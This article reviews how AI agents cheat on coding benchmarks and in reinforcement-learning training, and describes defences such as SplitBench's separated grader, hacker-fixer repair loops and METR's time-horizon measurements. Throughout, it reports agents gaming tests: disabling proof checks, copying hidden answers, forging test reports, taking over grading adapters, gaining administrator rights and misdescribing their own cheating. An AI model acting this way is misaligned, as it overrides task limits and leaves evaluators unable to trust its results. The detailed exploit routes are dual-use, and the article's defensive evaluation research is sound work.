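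Two runs from Terminal-Bench 3 show that a passing score can be misleading even when the verifier is isolated. In one, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. Its submission contained a setting that switched off part of that check. The verifier rebuilt the project from the submitted files and gave full marks to an invalid proof. In the other, the agent had to work out which customer records belonged to the same person. It found the answers in a public copy of the task, converted them to the required format and passed all ten tests. A different agent solved the same task properly and received the same score. The grader could not distinguish the two solutions using the submitted files.

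Zheng and colleagues used these properties to build BenchShield, a tool that scans a task's files for possible exploits and then records what happens during a run. On Terminal-Bench 3, the scan found 77% of the complete exploit paths that the reviewers had found, compared with 23% for BenchJack. The comparison may have put BenchJack at a disadvantage, because the researchers had to translate its findings into their own seven properties. In the test of run records, BenchShield cleared none of the 60 runs with a known exploit. It marked 50 as violations, reported that two showed only a vulnerable task, and gave no verdict on eight.

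Zheng and colleagues estimated the effect of the separate verifier by asking whether the recorded exploits would still have worked. They did not rerun the agents with the verifier in place, so the estimate does not account for agents that might have tried another exploit when the first one failed.

### Comparing data outside the sandbox

Some graders can avoid running the agent's work. In Thaman's benchmark, most tasks produce a data file, such as the list of identifiers from the log. The grader runs outside the sandbox, reads only one output folder and recomputes the expected result from data the agent has not seen. A second check searches the log of commands and file accesses for signs of an exploit.

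Thaman tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, each on 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of linked tasks. The runs had no network access, and each task had a 15-minute limit. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The average rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8% in the hardened setting, which, for example, removes the grader's index from the log task. The agents solved as many tasks in this setting as before.

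The drop is large for such a small change, but Thaman's grader ran outside the sandbox in the ordinary setting too, so the drop reflects the removal of shortcuts more than the position of the grader. The benchmark also included some shortcuts on purpose. Most of the models are at least a year old, and nobody had told them to cheat. The result supports removing stray answers before a run, but it is weaker evidence about an agent that is searching for a way around the restrictions.

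### An attacker who has read the tests

Zeng and colleagues tested that harder case on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. They first gave each task a separate verifier that received only files on an automatically generated list. Two copies of GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model, then took turns for up to 15 rounds. One could read the verifier's code and tried to pass without doing the task. The other repaired any weakness the first found. A repair counted only if it passed a review, known honest solutions still passed, and a fresh attempt at the task succeeded.

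The researchers then told stronger models to attack the results. These are the figures for Claude Opus 5:

| Share of attempts that succeeded | Original tasks | Separate verifier | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attack without access to the tests | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack guided by published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack by a model that can read the tests | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

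Separation alone stopped most of the published exploits but did almost nothing against a model that could read the tests. This limits Zheng and colleagues' estimate, because an attacker who knows how the tests work can replace a blocked exploit with a new one.

Repairs without separation also achieved little. When Zeng and colleagues ran the same process but left the verifier in the agent's container, informed attacks still succeeded 92.8% of the time, and published exploits 82.0%. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) reports that repairs made with an earlier version of the method reduced the success rate of documented exploits only from 50% to 39% on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks. An evaluator who can do both should therefore separate the verifier first, then repair any remaining vulnerabilities.

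A task to fix a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library, shows why informed attacks are hard to stop. At first the verifier received the whole project folder, so the agent's version of the tests could replace the real ones. The repair sent only the one file the agent needed to change and gave the verifier its own tests. But that file still had to run alongside those tests. The attacking model kept finding parts of the test process that the submitted code could influence, and the repairing model closed each one. Opus 5 failed in all three attempts against the final version, but succeeded in all three against a version that had received a single repair based on a collection of earlier attacks.

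The remaining 63.1% comes from a severe test, because the researchers told the model to cheat and showed it the verifier's code. That code would include any expected outputs written into the tests, so some attacks may have needed only those answers. GPT-5.6 Sol judged which successes counted as cheating, and it may have made mistakes. The rate after repairs was higher on KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors. Informed attacks by Opus 5 still succeeded there 81.1% of the time.

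Without the three checks on each repair, the repairs were stricter and the success rate of informed attacks on Terminal-Bench fell further, to 57.5%. But the success rate of honest attempts also fell, from 91.2% to 71.2%, because some of the repairs rejected correct work.

Houlamy and colleagues point out that, even after the repairs, the verifier still determines the result in the environment where the agent's code runs. Their framework, SplitBench, moves that step outside the environment.

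### When cheating earns a reward

A wrong verdict produces a wrong score in an evaluation, and in training it also changes the model. For example, OpenAI's training rewarded an agent for copying the hidden software library it was supposed to recreate. According to OpenAI, the task let the agent send test inputs to the original library and see whether the outputs matched. The connection to the library should have carried only inputs and outputs.

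Comparing outputs could not have caught the copying, because a copy behaves exactly like the original. Of the six failures, this was disclosure of the answer, after which every later grading step could work correctly and the verdict could still be wrong. A check for copied code might have flagged the submission, but an agent could evade it by rewriting the copied code.

Reinforcement learning makes the steps in above-average attempts more likely. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task like this. It works honestly in 90 of them and succeeds in nine, and it takes the shortcut in the other 10 and always succeeds. The average reward is 0.19. Honest attempts earn 0.10 on average, which is below that, while shortcuts earn 1. Training therefore pushes the model towards the shortcut and, on balance, away from honest work. If the grader gave the shortcuts nothing, the average would be 0.09 and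 the push would go the other way. (These numbers are illustrative, and real training methods are more complicated.)

A copied library is useful only once, but the habit of looking for weak points can carry over to other tasks. OpenAI describes a similar case in which an agent had to change a post's update time to a particular value on a test website that had no way to set it. The agent gained administrator rights over its environment, changed the time and received the reward.

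In later reviews of the models' written reasoning, OpenAI found that cheating of this kind increased over the training runs leading up to the Hugging Face incident. Most of it was more ordinary, such as finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. The increase is consistent with rewards having taught the behaviour, but doesn't prove it, because the models were also becoming more capable.

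Thaman's results offer some independent support. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning. R1-Zero exploited 13.9% of tasks, compared with 0.6% for V3. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rewards.

OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. It also says the line between a reward hack and a legitimate solution is hard to draw during training, because developers sometimes want an agent to find an unexpected shortcut. Copying the hidden library clearly crossed that line, because the task instructions required the agent to work without it.

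## SplitBench: keeping the answers away from the agent's code

SplitBench runs the agent's code in one environment and checks the result in another. The first environment receives the test inputs but never the expected answers, so the agent's code can't read the answers there or tamper with the comparison. Houlamy and colleagues published the framework as a preprint on 23 November 2026. They converted 180 existing tasks to it, then had a strong model try to cheat on every one.

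### What the attacker may know

The threat model assumes that the agent knows everything about how it will be graded, including the grading code, except the hidden test data (such as expected answers and unreleased test cases) and any random numbers that generate the test inputs. After the agent stops, its submitted code can take over the environment it runs in and return false results in exactly the format the grader requires.

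SplitBench has four security goals:

- Mutual isolation: the agent and the grader run in separate environments, and the agent's work reaches the grader through one defined channel.
- Verdict integrity: only the grader decides whether an attempt passes, whatever the agent's code reports.
- Test case isolation: one test case can't affect another.
- Access control: the agent can reach only what the task's policy allows.

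These goals cover the six kinds of failure described in the previous section. Mutual isolation deals with disclosed answers and altered checks, while verdict integrity deals with forged results and malicious output. Test case isolation stops interference between cases, and access control limits the misuse of permitted access.

All four depend on the containers or virtual machines that separate the environments. Houlamy and colleagues assume that this isolation works and that developers will patch its flaws, partly with the help of AI agents that search for them. After OpenAI's July incident, this is a large assumption. If an agent broke out of a Docker container through a kernel flaw, every boundary in SplitBench would fail. Evaluators could make this harder by using microVMs instead. If SplitBench itself set up a container badly, for example by omitting a network rule, that would count as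 a flaw in the framework.

The researchers also trust each benchmark's authors to have written tests that capture the task, and they exclude leaks through hardware timing.

### Programming contests had the problem first

Organisers of programming contests also run code from people who may be trying to cheat. Forišek's *Security of Programming Contest Systems* (2006) proposed designing a contest system like any other secure IT system. Mareš's *Security of Grading Systems* (2021) describes how one widely used design fell short of that.

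Since 2010, the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, has asked contestants to write functions instead of complete programs. The organisers combine these functions with a small grader, and the two run as one process. In Mareš's example, a guessing game, the grader picks a whole number from 0 to 1,000,000, and the contestant's function has to find it with at most 20 questions of the form "is it less than x?". Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possibilities, so 20 questions are just enough for a good method.

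The grader counts the questions, but it keeps the count in memory that the contestant's code can also change, so a dishonest submission can ask an unlimited number. Organisers gave the grader's internal parts hard-to-guess names and had the grader write a secret string at the start of its output, but some contestants still cheated. Mareš argues that further fixes of this kind are futile, because nobody can maintain a proper security boundary between two such programs inside one process.

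He recommends doing all the checking outside the sandbox, after the submitted program has stopped. The guessing game requires back-and-forth with the program, so a separate process outside the sandbox would hold the number and the count and answer questions through a narrow connection. This may be too slow for games with very many exchanges, a case he left for further work.

Feedback can also leak hidden data. If a contest reports how much time and memory a submission used on each test, the submission can choose those amounts to encode information about its input. Mareš estimates that memory use can carry 8 bits per test (256 distinguishable levels) and running time about 5 (49 distinguishable times). Over ten tests, a submission can leak about 130 bits, enough to reveal the sizes of the hidden inputs. SplitBench avoids this by giving the agent no feedback from the evaluation.

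Houlamy and colleagues present SplitBench as the first framework in the scientific literature to separate running a task's tests from judging the results. That claim can hold only for coding-agent benchmarks, since Mareš had recommended the same separation for contests five years earlier. Related precautions had also begun to appear in work on agents. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (October 2026) keeps expected answers and private random seeds outside the agent's workspace. The verifier also had to reject forged success messages before the experiment could begin. SplitBench's main contribution is to apply the idea to large existing benchmarks and measure how well it works.

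### One expression in seven steps

In the DeepSWE task from the previous section, the agent must extend ABS, a small scripting language, so that `"abcdef"[::2]` returns "ace". In the original benchmark, one test file contains the expression, the expected result "ace" and the code that compares the actual result with the expected one. That file runs together with the agent's version of ABS.

SplitBench moves the expected answer and the comparison to the Oracle, a grading program on the trusted side. The Oracle reads the task's hidden data, releases the test inputs and later grades the output it gets back.

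| Step | What happens | Where the test's `"abcdef"[::2]` is | Where the expected "ace" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent edits the source code of ABS | Hidden data | Hidden data |
| 2 | SplitBench captures the files the agent changed | Hidden data | Hidden data |
| 3 | SplitBench copies those files onto a clean version of the project and builds ABS | Hidden data | Hidden data |
| 4 | The Oracle releases the inputs, and the agent's version of ABS runs them in a fresh environment | Trusted side and evaluation environment | Trusted side |
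| 5 | SplitBench collects the values that came out | Trusted side and evaluation environment | Trusted side |
| 6 | SplitBench checks the format and size of the results | Trusted side | Trusted side |
| 7 | The Oracle compares the returned value with the expected one | Trusted side | Trusted side |

If the agent did the task correctly, the string "ace" appears in the untrusted environment at steps 4 and 5, but only as the output of the agent's own code. Anyone who understands the task can also work out the string. SplitBench prevents the agent's code from changing the copy that the Oracle uses for the comparison.

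During step 1 the agent can run any expressions, and none of these runs count. After it stops, a separate capture environment compares the project with the baseline, the task's original environment image. It records each changed file with a digest, a short fingerprint of the file's contents. These files form the candidate, the only thing that passes from the agent's environment into the evaluation. For this task, the capture leaves out test files and compiled files. Background processes and altered system tools do not pass into the evaluation either.

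An agent could write a file that takes over the capture environment. That environment has no network connection, and SplitBench checks the list it returns against the permitted folders and size limits. A takeover could therefore add only files the agent could have written anyway.

In step 3, SplitBench builds ABS once, with no test inputs present, and saves the environment as a snapshot. The task's 12 original tests contain 109 inputs, which the conversion groups into four cases. Each case starts from its own copy of the snapshot, and SplitBench destroys that copy afterwards. In the Terminal-Bench task where a program's Python run could tamper with its C run, the two runs now use separate environments.

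The Oracle has two functions, `plan` and `judge`. `plan` splits each hidden entry into a challenge, which goes to the evaluation environment, and a context, which the Oracle keeps. Here the challenge contains `"abcdef"[::2]` and the context contains "ace". A program called the adapter feeds each expression to the agent's version of ABS and reports the type and value of the result, which `judge` then compares with the context. The adapter contains no expected answers and does not check whether results are correct. For this task, the adapter takes 57 lines of Python and 244 of Go, and the Oracle takes 259 lines of Python.

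SplitBench treats everything that comes back as hostile input. The adapter's report must be a single value in JSON, a text format for structured data. It can contain only the declared fields, each within a set limit. SplitBench itself labels each report with the case it belongs to, so code that has taken over one case can't present its output as the result of another. The Oracle runs in its own process with time and memory limits, and if a report makes it crash, the case fails.

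A timeout or a crash in the evaluation environment also fails the case. If the infrastructure breaks, the attempt is invalid and gets no verdict. Zheng and colleagues found that none of the six protections they studied improved the handling of failures, but SplitBench improves it with a simple counting rule.

Some tasks don't require the agent's code to run. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent looks at a picture of a chessboard and writes the winning moves to a file. The Oracle reads the captured file and compares the moves with the correct ones, so SplitBench skips steps 3 to 5.

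### A forged "pass" and a forged "ace"

The adapter has to run the agent's code, so the code can take over the adapter. If the code then reports that every test passed, the Oracle ignores the report. It requires a value for `"abcdef"[::2]` and fails the case if it doesn't receive one.

If the code returns "ace" without slicing anything, the Oracle still accepts it, because it can't distinguish a forged correct value from a computed one.

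How much this matters depends on whether the agent could have known the inputs. The agent's code first receives them during the evaluation, which runs after the agent has stopped and without a network connection. To return the right value for an unfamiliar expression, the code has to do the task of working out which letters the slice selects.

If a test uses three published inputs, the agent's code can pass by looking up the answers in a table with three entries. If the Oracle instead drew three inputs at random from a million possibilities, a table of 1,000 answers would cover all three with a probability of (1,000/1,000,000)³, or one in a billion. SplitBench supports random inputs with a secret seed, a number from which `plan` generates them. An agent that has read the Oracle's code still can't predict the inputs without the seed.

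Houlamy and colleagues used the seed only where the original tests already drew random inputs, to keep each benchmark's tests unchanged. The inputs in the ABS task are fixed and public, so an agent that remembered all 109 could answer from a table. To prevent this, an evaluator has to write new inputs and keep them unpublished.

SplitBench also makes an exception for regression tests, which check that a program's existing features still work. A DeepSWE task can have thousands of them, and Houlamy and colleagues judged that converting each one would take a lot of work for little benefit. So in 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, SplitBench accepts whatever the original test program reports for these tests. Forging the reports isn't enough to pass, because the Oracle still compares values for the new feature. But an agent that added the feature and broke something else could hide the damage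 by forging them.

### The relay and the egress proxy

The agent has to contact its model and may need to download software. SplitBench gives the agent's environment at most two outbound network routes, each through a component in its own container. The relay forwards requests to the model's provider. The egress proxy, which only some tasks need, allows connections only to permitted domains.

As in Airlock, the relay adds the real credentials itself, so the agent never holds them. By default, the relay forwards only requests for the model's output. This blocks web searches run by the provider and file storage on a shared account, where one run could leave files for another.

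Researchers at Northwestern University tested coding agents on 112 real security bugs. According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026), one agent used an open search tool to fetch the project's own fix within its first four tool calls. Another found a related fix in the project's version history and reproduced it almost line for line. SplitBench's default settings would have blocked the first agent's search but would not have stopped the second agent, because the history was already in its workspace.

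The proxy rejects a connection to a permitted name if the name resolves to an internal address or if the encrypted connection is meant for a different hostname. Firewall rules on the host machine stop the relay and the proxy from reaching that machine or private networks, even if an agent takes them over. As described, these rules don't stop a compromised proxy from contacting other public addresses. Blocking those connections would take a second firewall, as it would have for OpenAI's package service.

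A list of permitted domains also doesn't control what the agent does after it connects. Suppose a task permits a code-hosting site because the agent needs one library from it. The agent could download the library, read a published solution, leave notes for a later run or attack the site. In each case the proxy receives an encrypted connection to the same permitted domain.

A proxy that approved individual requests could distinguish downloads from uploads, but it would have to decrypt the agent's traffic, which would put more complicated code into the trusted computing base. Houlamy and colleagues leave such a proxy for future work.

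### Converting 180 of 202 tasks

To find out whether existing benchmarks could use SplitBench, Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert every task in two of them. They succeeded with 68 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (76%) and 112 of the 113 in DeepSWE v1.1 (99%).

Fourteen of the 22 failures result from SplitBench's design. Five tasks needed special privileges or system folders, and four set a speed target, which SplitBench can't check because the agent's code controls the environment it runs in. Three were meant to produce a running process, such as a server, and two left their results outside any folder that SplitBench could capture. Of the other eight, five exceeded size limits or the limits of the researchers' machine, two came with reference solutions that failed the tasks' own tests, and one failed because safeguards stopped the model from doing the conversion.

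AI agents, all running on Claude Opus 5.5, did the conversions. One agent rewrote the grading and a reviewer agent looked for ways to break it, and they repeated this until the reviewer approved. The median task took just under two hours and would have cost about $10 at Anthropic's public prices. All 180 tasks came to about $3,000, or nearly $17 each on average, so some cost far more than the median. These figures exclude the agents that coordinated the work and any changes made after the researchers revised their rules.

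The reviewer objected to 173 of the 180 conversions before approving them, and found at least one security problem in 67. A single pass by a capable model would therefore have left many graders insecure.

Each conversion then had to pass a qualification test with four kinds of submission:

- The benchmark's reference solution had to pass both the original grader and SplitBench.
- A submission that changed nothing had to fail both.
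- Plausible wrong solutions had to get the same verdict from both.
- Attacks on the grading had to fail SplitBench, whatever the original grader did with them.

The unchanged submission detects graders that give points for no work, and the wrong solutions detect conversions that are stricter or more lenient than the original. The energy study similarly required its verifier to accept the original version of a software library and reject a version with a deliberately added defect.

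The original graders accepted 230 of the 429 attacks in the qualification (54%), and SplitBench accepted none. The 230 successful attacks are more informative than SplitBench's zero, because a conversion that accepted an attack could not have qualified. In one of them, the agent was supposed to repair a vulnerable file, and the original grader passed a submission that deleted the file instead.

### Agreement with the original graders

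To test whether the secure grader rejects good work, Houlamy and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol attempt the converted tasks honestly, twice under each grader. They then regraded the files from each attempt with the other grader. They left out five tasks whose original tests check something that a copy of the files doesn't preserve, such as a server the agent left running.

The two graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7%). Five of the 18 disagreements came from a DeepSWE task where the original grader counted crashed tests as passed. Another involved a program whose result depended on timing. In the other 12, the agent had edited the test files or added tests that didn't compile. The original grader ran the agent's versions, while SplitBench used the benchmark's own. Help Net Security describes a similar problem in the Northwestern study, where an agent's own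 test clashed with the maintainers' test file and the benchmark marked a correct fix as a failure.

The 98.7% agreement rate excludes seven comparisons because of a conversion error. On two tasks, SplitBench refused to grade submissions that contained symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. Counting all seven comparisons as disagreements would lower the rate to 98.2%.

Agents also passed about as many tasks under SplitBench as under the original graders. Sonnet passed 121 and 120 tasks in its two runs with the original graders, and 118 and 125 under SplitBench. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 142 both times with the original graders, and 140 and 134 under SplitBench. The small drop could be due to chance or to the stricter environment, which turns off web search and discards software installed outside the task's folders. The median attempt time rose from 152 to 157 seconds for Sonnet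 and from 279 to 280 seconds for GPT-6.1 Sol.

These results come from agents that were trying to do the tasks, so they show that SplitBench is fair to honest work.

### 360 attempts to cheat

For the adversarial trial, Houlamy and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 to get a passing verdict without solving the task. It made two attempts at each of the 180 tasks, one with only the task and a description of SplitBench, and one in which it could also read the adapter and the Oracle's code, but not the hidden data.

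| Result | Limited knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 180 | 180 |
| Stopped by the model's safeguards | 41 | 12 |
| Completed | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected by SplitBench | 117 | 126 |
| Passed because the original tests were weak | 14 | 33 |
| Passed using only public answers | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed because of a conversion error | 1 | 1 |
| Passed because of a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

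SplitBench rejected 243 of the 307 completed attempts, or 79%. The preprint's abstract gives 75%, which covers only the attempts with full knowledge.

Weak tests account for 47 of the 64 undeserved passes. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to count the tokens, or pieces of text, in a dataset and write the number to a file. The test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the file, so a file listing every number below ten million passed. A DeepSWE task asks the agent to write code that converts a geographical index into data that a program can store. The tests encode and decode the index within one running program, so the attacker passed by returning a reference to the original object in memory instead of storable data.

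Another attempt passed a Terminal-Bench proof task by switching off one of the prover's soundness checks, much as in the Lean case Zheng and colleagues found.

When the researchers ran the original graders on these 47 submissions, 40 also passed there. The other seven failed for reasons unrelated to the attack. The weak tests were spread over 34 tasks, 29 from Terminal-Bench (43% of its converted tasks) and five from DeepSWE (4%), so the quality of a benchmark's tests can matter more than the framework that runs them.

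The 12 passes that used only public answers relied on values the model had remembered or found online. The researchers consider these passes out of scope, because no grader can hide answers that a benchmark has already published. They still count as undeserved passes for anyone using the score.

The reviewing agents missed both conversion errors. One conversion didn't test the server that the agent was supposed to set up. In the chess task, a comment in the Oracle's code stated the expected move, and the attacker read it. A careful person could have caught either error, and Houlamy and colleagues recommend that a person review every conversion if nobody runs an attack campaign like theirs.

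The three faked implementations come closest to exposing a weakness in the design, which is that the adapter loads the agent's code into its own process, much as the Olympiad's grader did, so the code can control what the adapter reports. In one task, the agent had to add rolling statistics to a software library, and its code passed the calls to another library that already had them. In another, the agent had to make a library reject certain unsafe values. It left the library unrepaired, took over the adapter and made it report the rejections the Oracle expected. In the last, the agent's code kept the tests from running and wrote the whole report itself. The attacker could infer the expected results from the task and the Oracle's code, without the hidden data.

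The original graders rejected all three submissions, but only because the attacker had tailored them to SplitBench's adapter. An adapter that ran the agent's code in a separate process would make a takeover harder, but it couldn't prevent a submission from producing the right values by the wrong method.

### How far to trust the zero

None of the 307 attempts passed through a flaw in SplitBench itself. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate of up to about 1% would be consistent with this result at the 95% confidence level. At a rate of 1%, an evaluation with 1,200 cheating runs would contain about 12 such passes. There was also at most one completed attempt per task with each level of knowledge, so an attacker with many tries might do better.

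The instructions also barred the attacker from breaking out of its container, attacking the relay, the proxy or the host, gaining extra privileges, or sending data to outside services. Houlamy and colleagues added these limits because the model's safeguards otherwise stopped it. They reviewed the relay and proxy code and the container settings themselves. The trial therefore tests the path from the submitted files to the verdict, but provides no evidence about how well the proxy would withstand agents like OpenAI's.

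Even with these limits, safeguards stopped 53 attempts, usually before the attacker had built anything. The researchers reasonably excluded these attempts, but nobody knows how they would have ended. The excluded attempts made up 23% of those with limited knowledge and 7% of those with full knowledge, so the table's two columns are harder to compare.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote, reviewed and attacked the conversions, so a weakness that this model tends to overlook could have survived all three stages. An attack by another company's model would be a more independent test.

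The 25% of fully informed attacks that succeeded here isn't directly comparable with the 63.1% that Zeng and colleagues measured on Terminal-Bench after their repairs. Zeng and colleagues' attacker could read any expected outputs written into the tests, and most of SplitBench's tasks come from DeepSWE, whose tests were much harder to fool. A smaller trial gives a closer comparison. Houlamy and colleagues ran their attacker against the original graders, and safeguards intervened in 264 of the 360 attempts. Of the 96 that finished, 71 passed without solving the task, and SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71. The attacker had not written them with SplitBench in mind, so the result probably overstates how well SplitBench resists attacks, and the researchers consider the sample too small for general claims.

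The 29 weak Terminal-Bench tasks come from version 2.0, so the maintainers may since have removed or repaired some of them. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists 66 tasks for version 4.0, which removed eight tasks from version 3.0 and revised 20.

No outside group appears to have reproduced the results or published a response to them. The researchers promise to release the code, the converted tasks and every attempt when the paper is formally published. Others will then be able to recompute the verdicts without running a model, because SplitBench stores the evidence for each case and its `judge` function always gives the same verdict on the same evidence. They will also be able to attack the parts that this trial did not attack.

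The relay records every request to the model from outside the agent's environment, so the agent can't edit that record as some of OpenAI's agents edited their transcripts. SplitBench doesn't use the record in its verdict, but it could help with the faked implementations. A reviewer who read it alongside the submitted code could see that an agent had set out to control the adapter. Houlamy and colleagues would leave the final decision in such cases to a person, because an agent's own writing might mislead an automated monitor.

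## METR and GPT-5.6 Sol: deciding whether a task was completed

In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the length of the programming tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The estimate was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model had cheated. METR (2026) published all three figures but did not consider any of them a robust measurement.

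### Three estimates from the same runs

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a person would need, not the time the agent spends working, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

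METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person t hours, the curve gives the model's chance of success as 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). Here h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

A strong model passes nearly all the short tasks, so its results on the few long ones largely determine h. As an illustration, suppose β is 0.6. If the model passes half of the eight-hour tasks, a curve through that point gives a horizon of eight hours. If it passes 80% of them, the horizon is about 80 hours, and at 90% it is about 310. Reclassifying a handful of long runs can therefore multiply the estimate, and the largest estimates extrapolate far beyond the length of any task in the test.

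| How METR counted cheating runs | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate already beyond the range METR considers reliable |

When METR counted cheating as failure, the top of the interval was eight times the bottom. When it discarded the cheating runs, the top was almost 900 times the bottom, at 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had given a range of 75 to 350 minutes, where the top is less than five times the bottom.

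METR defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the evaluation environment or using a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

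METR usually counts runs in which the model cheated as failures, which understates the model's ability if it could have done some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it may have been unable to do. Discarding them is fair only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't, and doing so left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so even the usual rule might have given a different figure with other instructions.

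METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Undetected cheating would probably have inflated those scores, so it doesn't undermine a conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. But METR's own test, which was the independent part of the evidence, could contribute little.

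### Report, result and route

METR's difficulty came from using one verdict to answer three questions: whether the agent reported success, whether the required result existed, and whether the agent used a permitted method to reach it. A yes to any one of these doesn't guarantee a yes to the others. For example, an agent that copies an expected answer out of hidden source code gets the correct result by forbidden means.

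The agent's own report is the weakest evidence, and it can be wrong even when the agent isn't cheating. *ArchEval* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 computer hardware design problems. In the hardest setting, an agent had to predict how well its design would perform without running a simulator. The four agents produced 56 working designs in 80 runs. For 19 of those designs, the agent had predicted an improvement over the reference design, but the simulator measured a loss.

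Asking an agent how it completed a task is no more reliable. For AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, researchers asked models that had attempted to cheat whether they had done anything suspicious. The models did not consistently acknowledge the attempt, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said it was permitted, which AISI thinks may reflect a genuine misunderstanding of the rules.

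An evaluator therefore needs other evidence, and each kind answers only part of the question.

| Evidence | What it shows about the result | What it shows about the route |
|---|---|---|
| Secret flag | The agent obtained the string | Nothing, if the string is available elsewhere |
| Hidden tests | The work behaves as expected in the cases tested | Little |
| Comparison with a reference program | The two programs match on the inputs tried | Nothing, because a copy also matches |
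| Final state of the system | The required change happened | Nothing about what caused it |
| Transcript | Little, without a separate check of the work | The steps the agent took, if the record is accurate |

### Flags and final states

A flag is easy to check and, if it is long and random, almost impossible to guess. It proves that the agent exploited a weakness only if the agent could not have obtained it any other way.

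*Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (December 2025) reports the cheating that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its old evaluation records. One of its benchmarks, Cybench, reuses 40 tasks from past hacking competitions, and many of those tasks have solutions online. GPT-5 used online solutions to solve tasks in three instances, and o3 did so in one. CAISI had also found that agents could read a configuration file containing the flag in one task. Every model tried to guess a flag on at least one task, but none succeeded.

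A new random flag for every run would make published flags useless, although an online walkthrough would still reveal the method. The secret that generates the flags also has to be inaccessible to the agent, since the agents in OpenAI's ExploitGym runs worked out how to generate flags themselves. Even if the flag is fully protected, obtaining it doesn't show which weakness the agent used.

Checking the final state of a system has the same limitation. In CVE-Bench, an agent must use a known software flaw to cause a particular effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. The scoring system monitors the server for that effect. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a crafted request that would put the server into an infinite loop. It sent an endless stream of random data instead, and the server stopped responding. The server had reached the required state, but the agent had not shown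 that it could exploit the flaw.

CAISI found unintended solutions of this kind by five models on its 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes. An evaluator could catch many of these solutions by also running the agent's attack on a control server with the intended flaw repaired. If that server goes down too, the attack doesn't depend on the flaw. The benchmark's developers have since closed several loopholes in an updated version.

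### Tests that accept wrong work and reject correct work

Hidden tests check the agent's work more closely than a flag does, but only in the cases they cover. CAISI reviewed one run by each of several models on 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked part of SWE-bench. It found five tasks that o4-mini had passed with changes that clearly would not work as real repairs. In one, a safety check was failing because some values overlapped. The bug report suggested removing the duplicates, but o4-mini disabled the check.

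Five in 498 is about 1%, and nobody had told the agent to cheat. The share can be much higher under deliberate attack, as with the 34 SplitBench tasks whose original tests were weak.

Tests can also reject correct solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks with frequent failures, but those 82 tasks make up at least 16% of the benchmark's 500.

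The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. If a test requires a detail that the task description never mentions, a model that remembers the published solution can supply it, while one that hasn't seen the solution has to guess, so passing may be better evidence of memory than of skill.

Faulty tests also create pressure to cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by changing tests so that they contradicted the task description. Agents were told to follow the description and stop if they found a flaw, so any pass meant that the agent had violated its instructions. GPT-5 passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests contradicted one another. When it could end the run by reporting that the task needed a person's attention, the rate fell to 9%. The same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. An evaluator who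 offers this option needs to record these reports separately from ordinary failures, because otherwise the agent has no reason to make them.

Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating in that experiment, but it also lowered honest scores, probably because tests help an honest agent understand what the task requires. Letting agents see the tests but not edit them restored the honest scores, though agents could still write code that recognised particular test cases.

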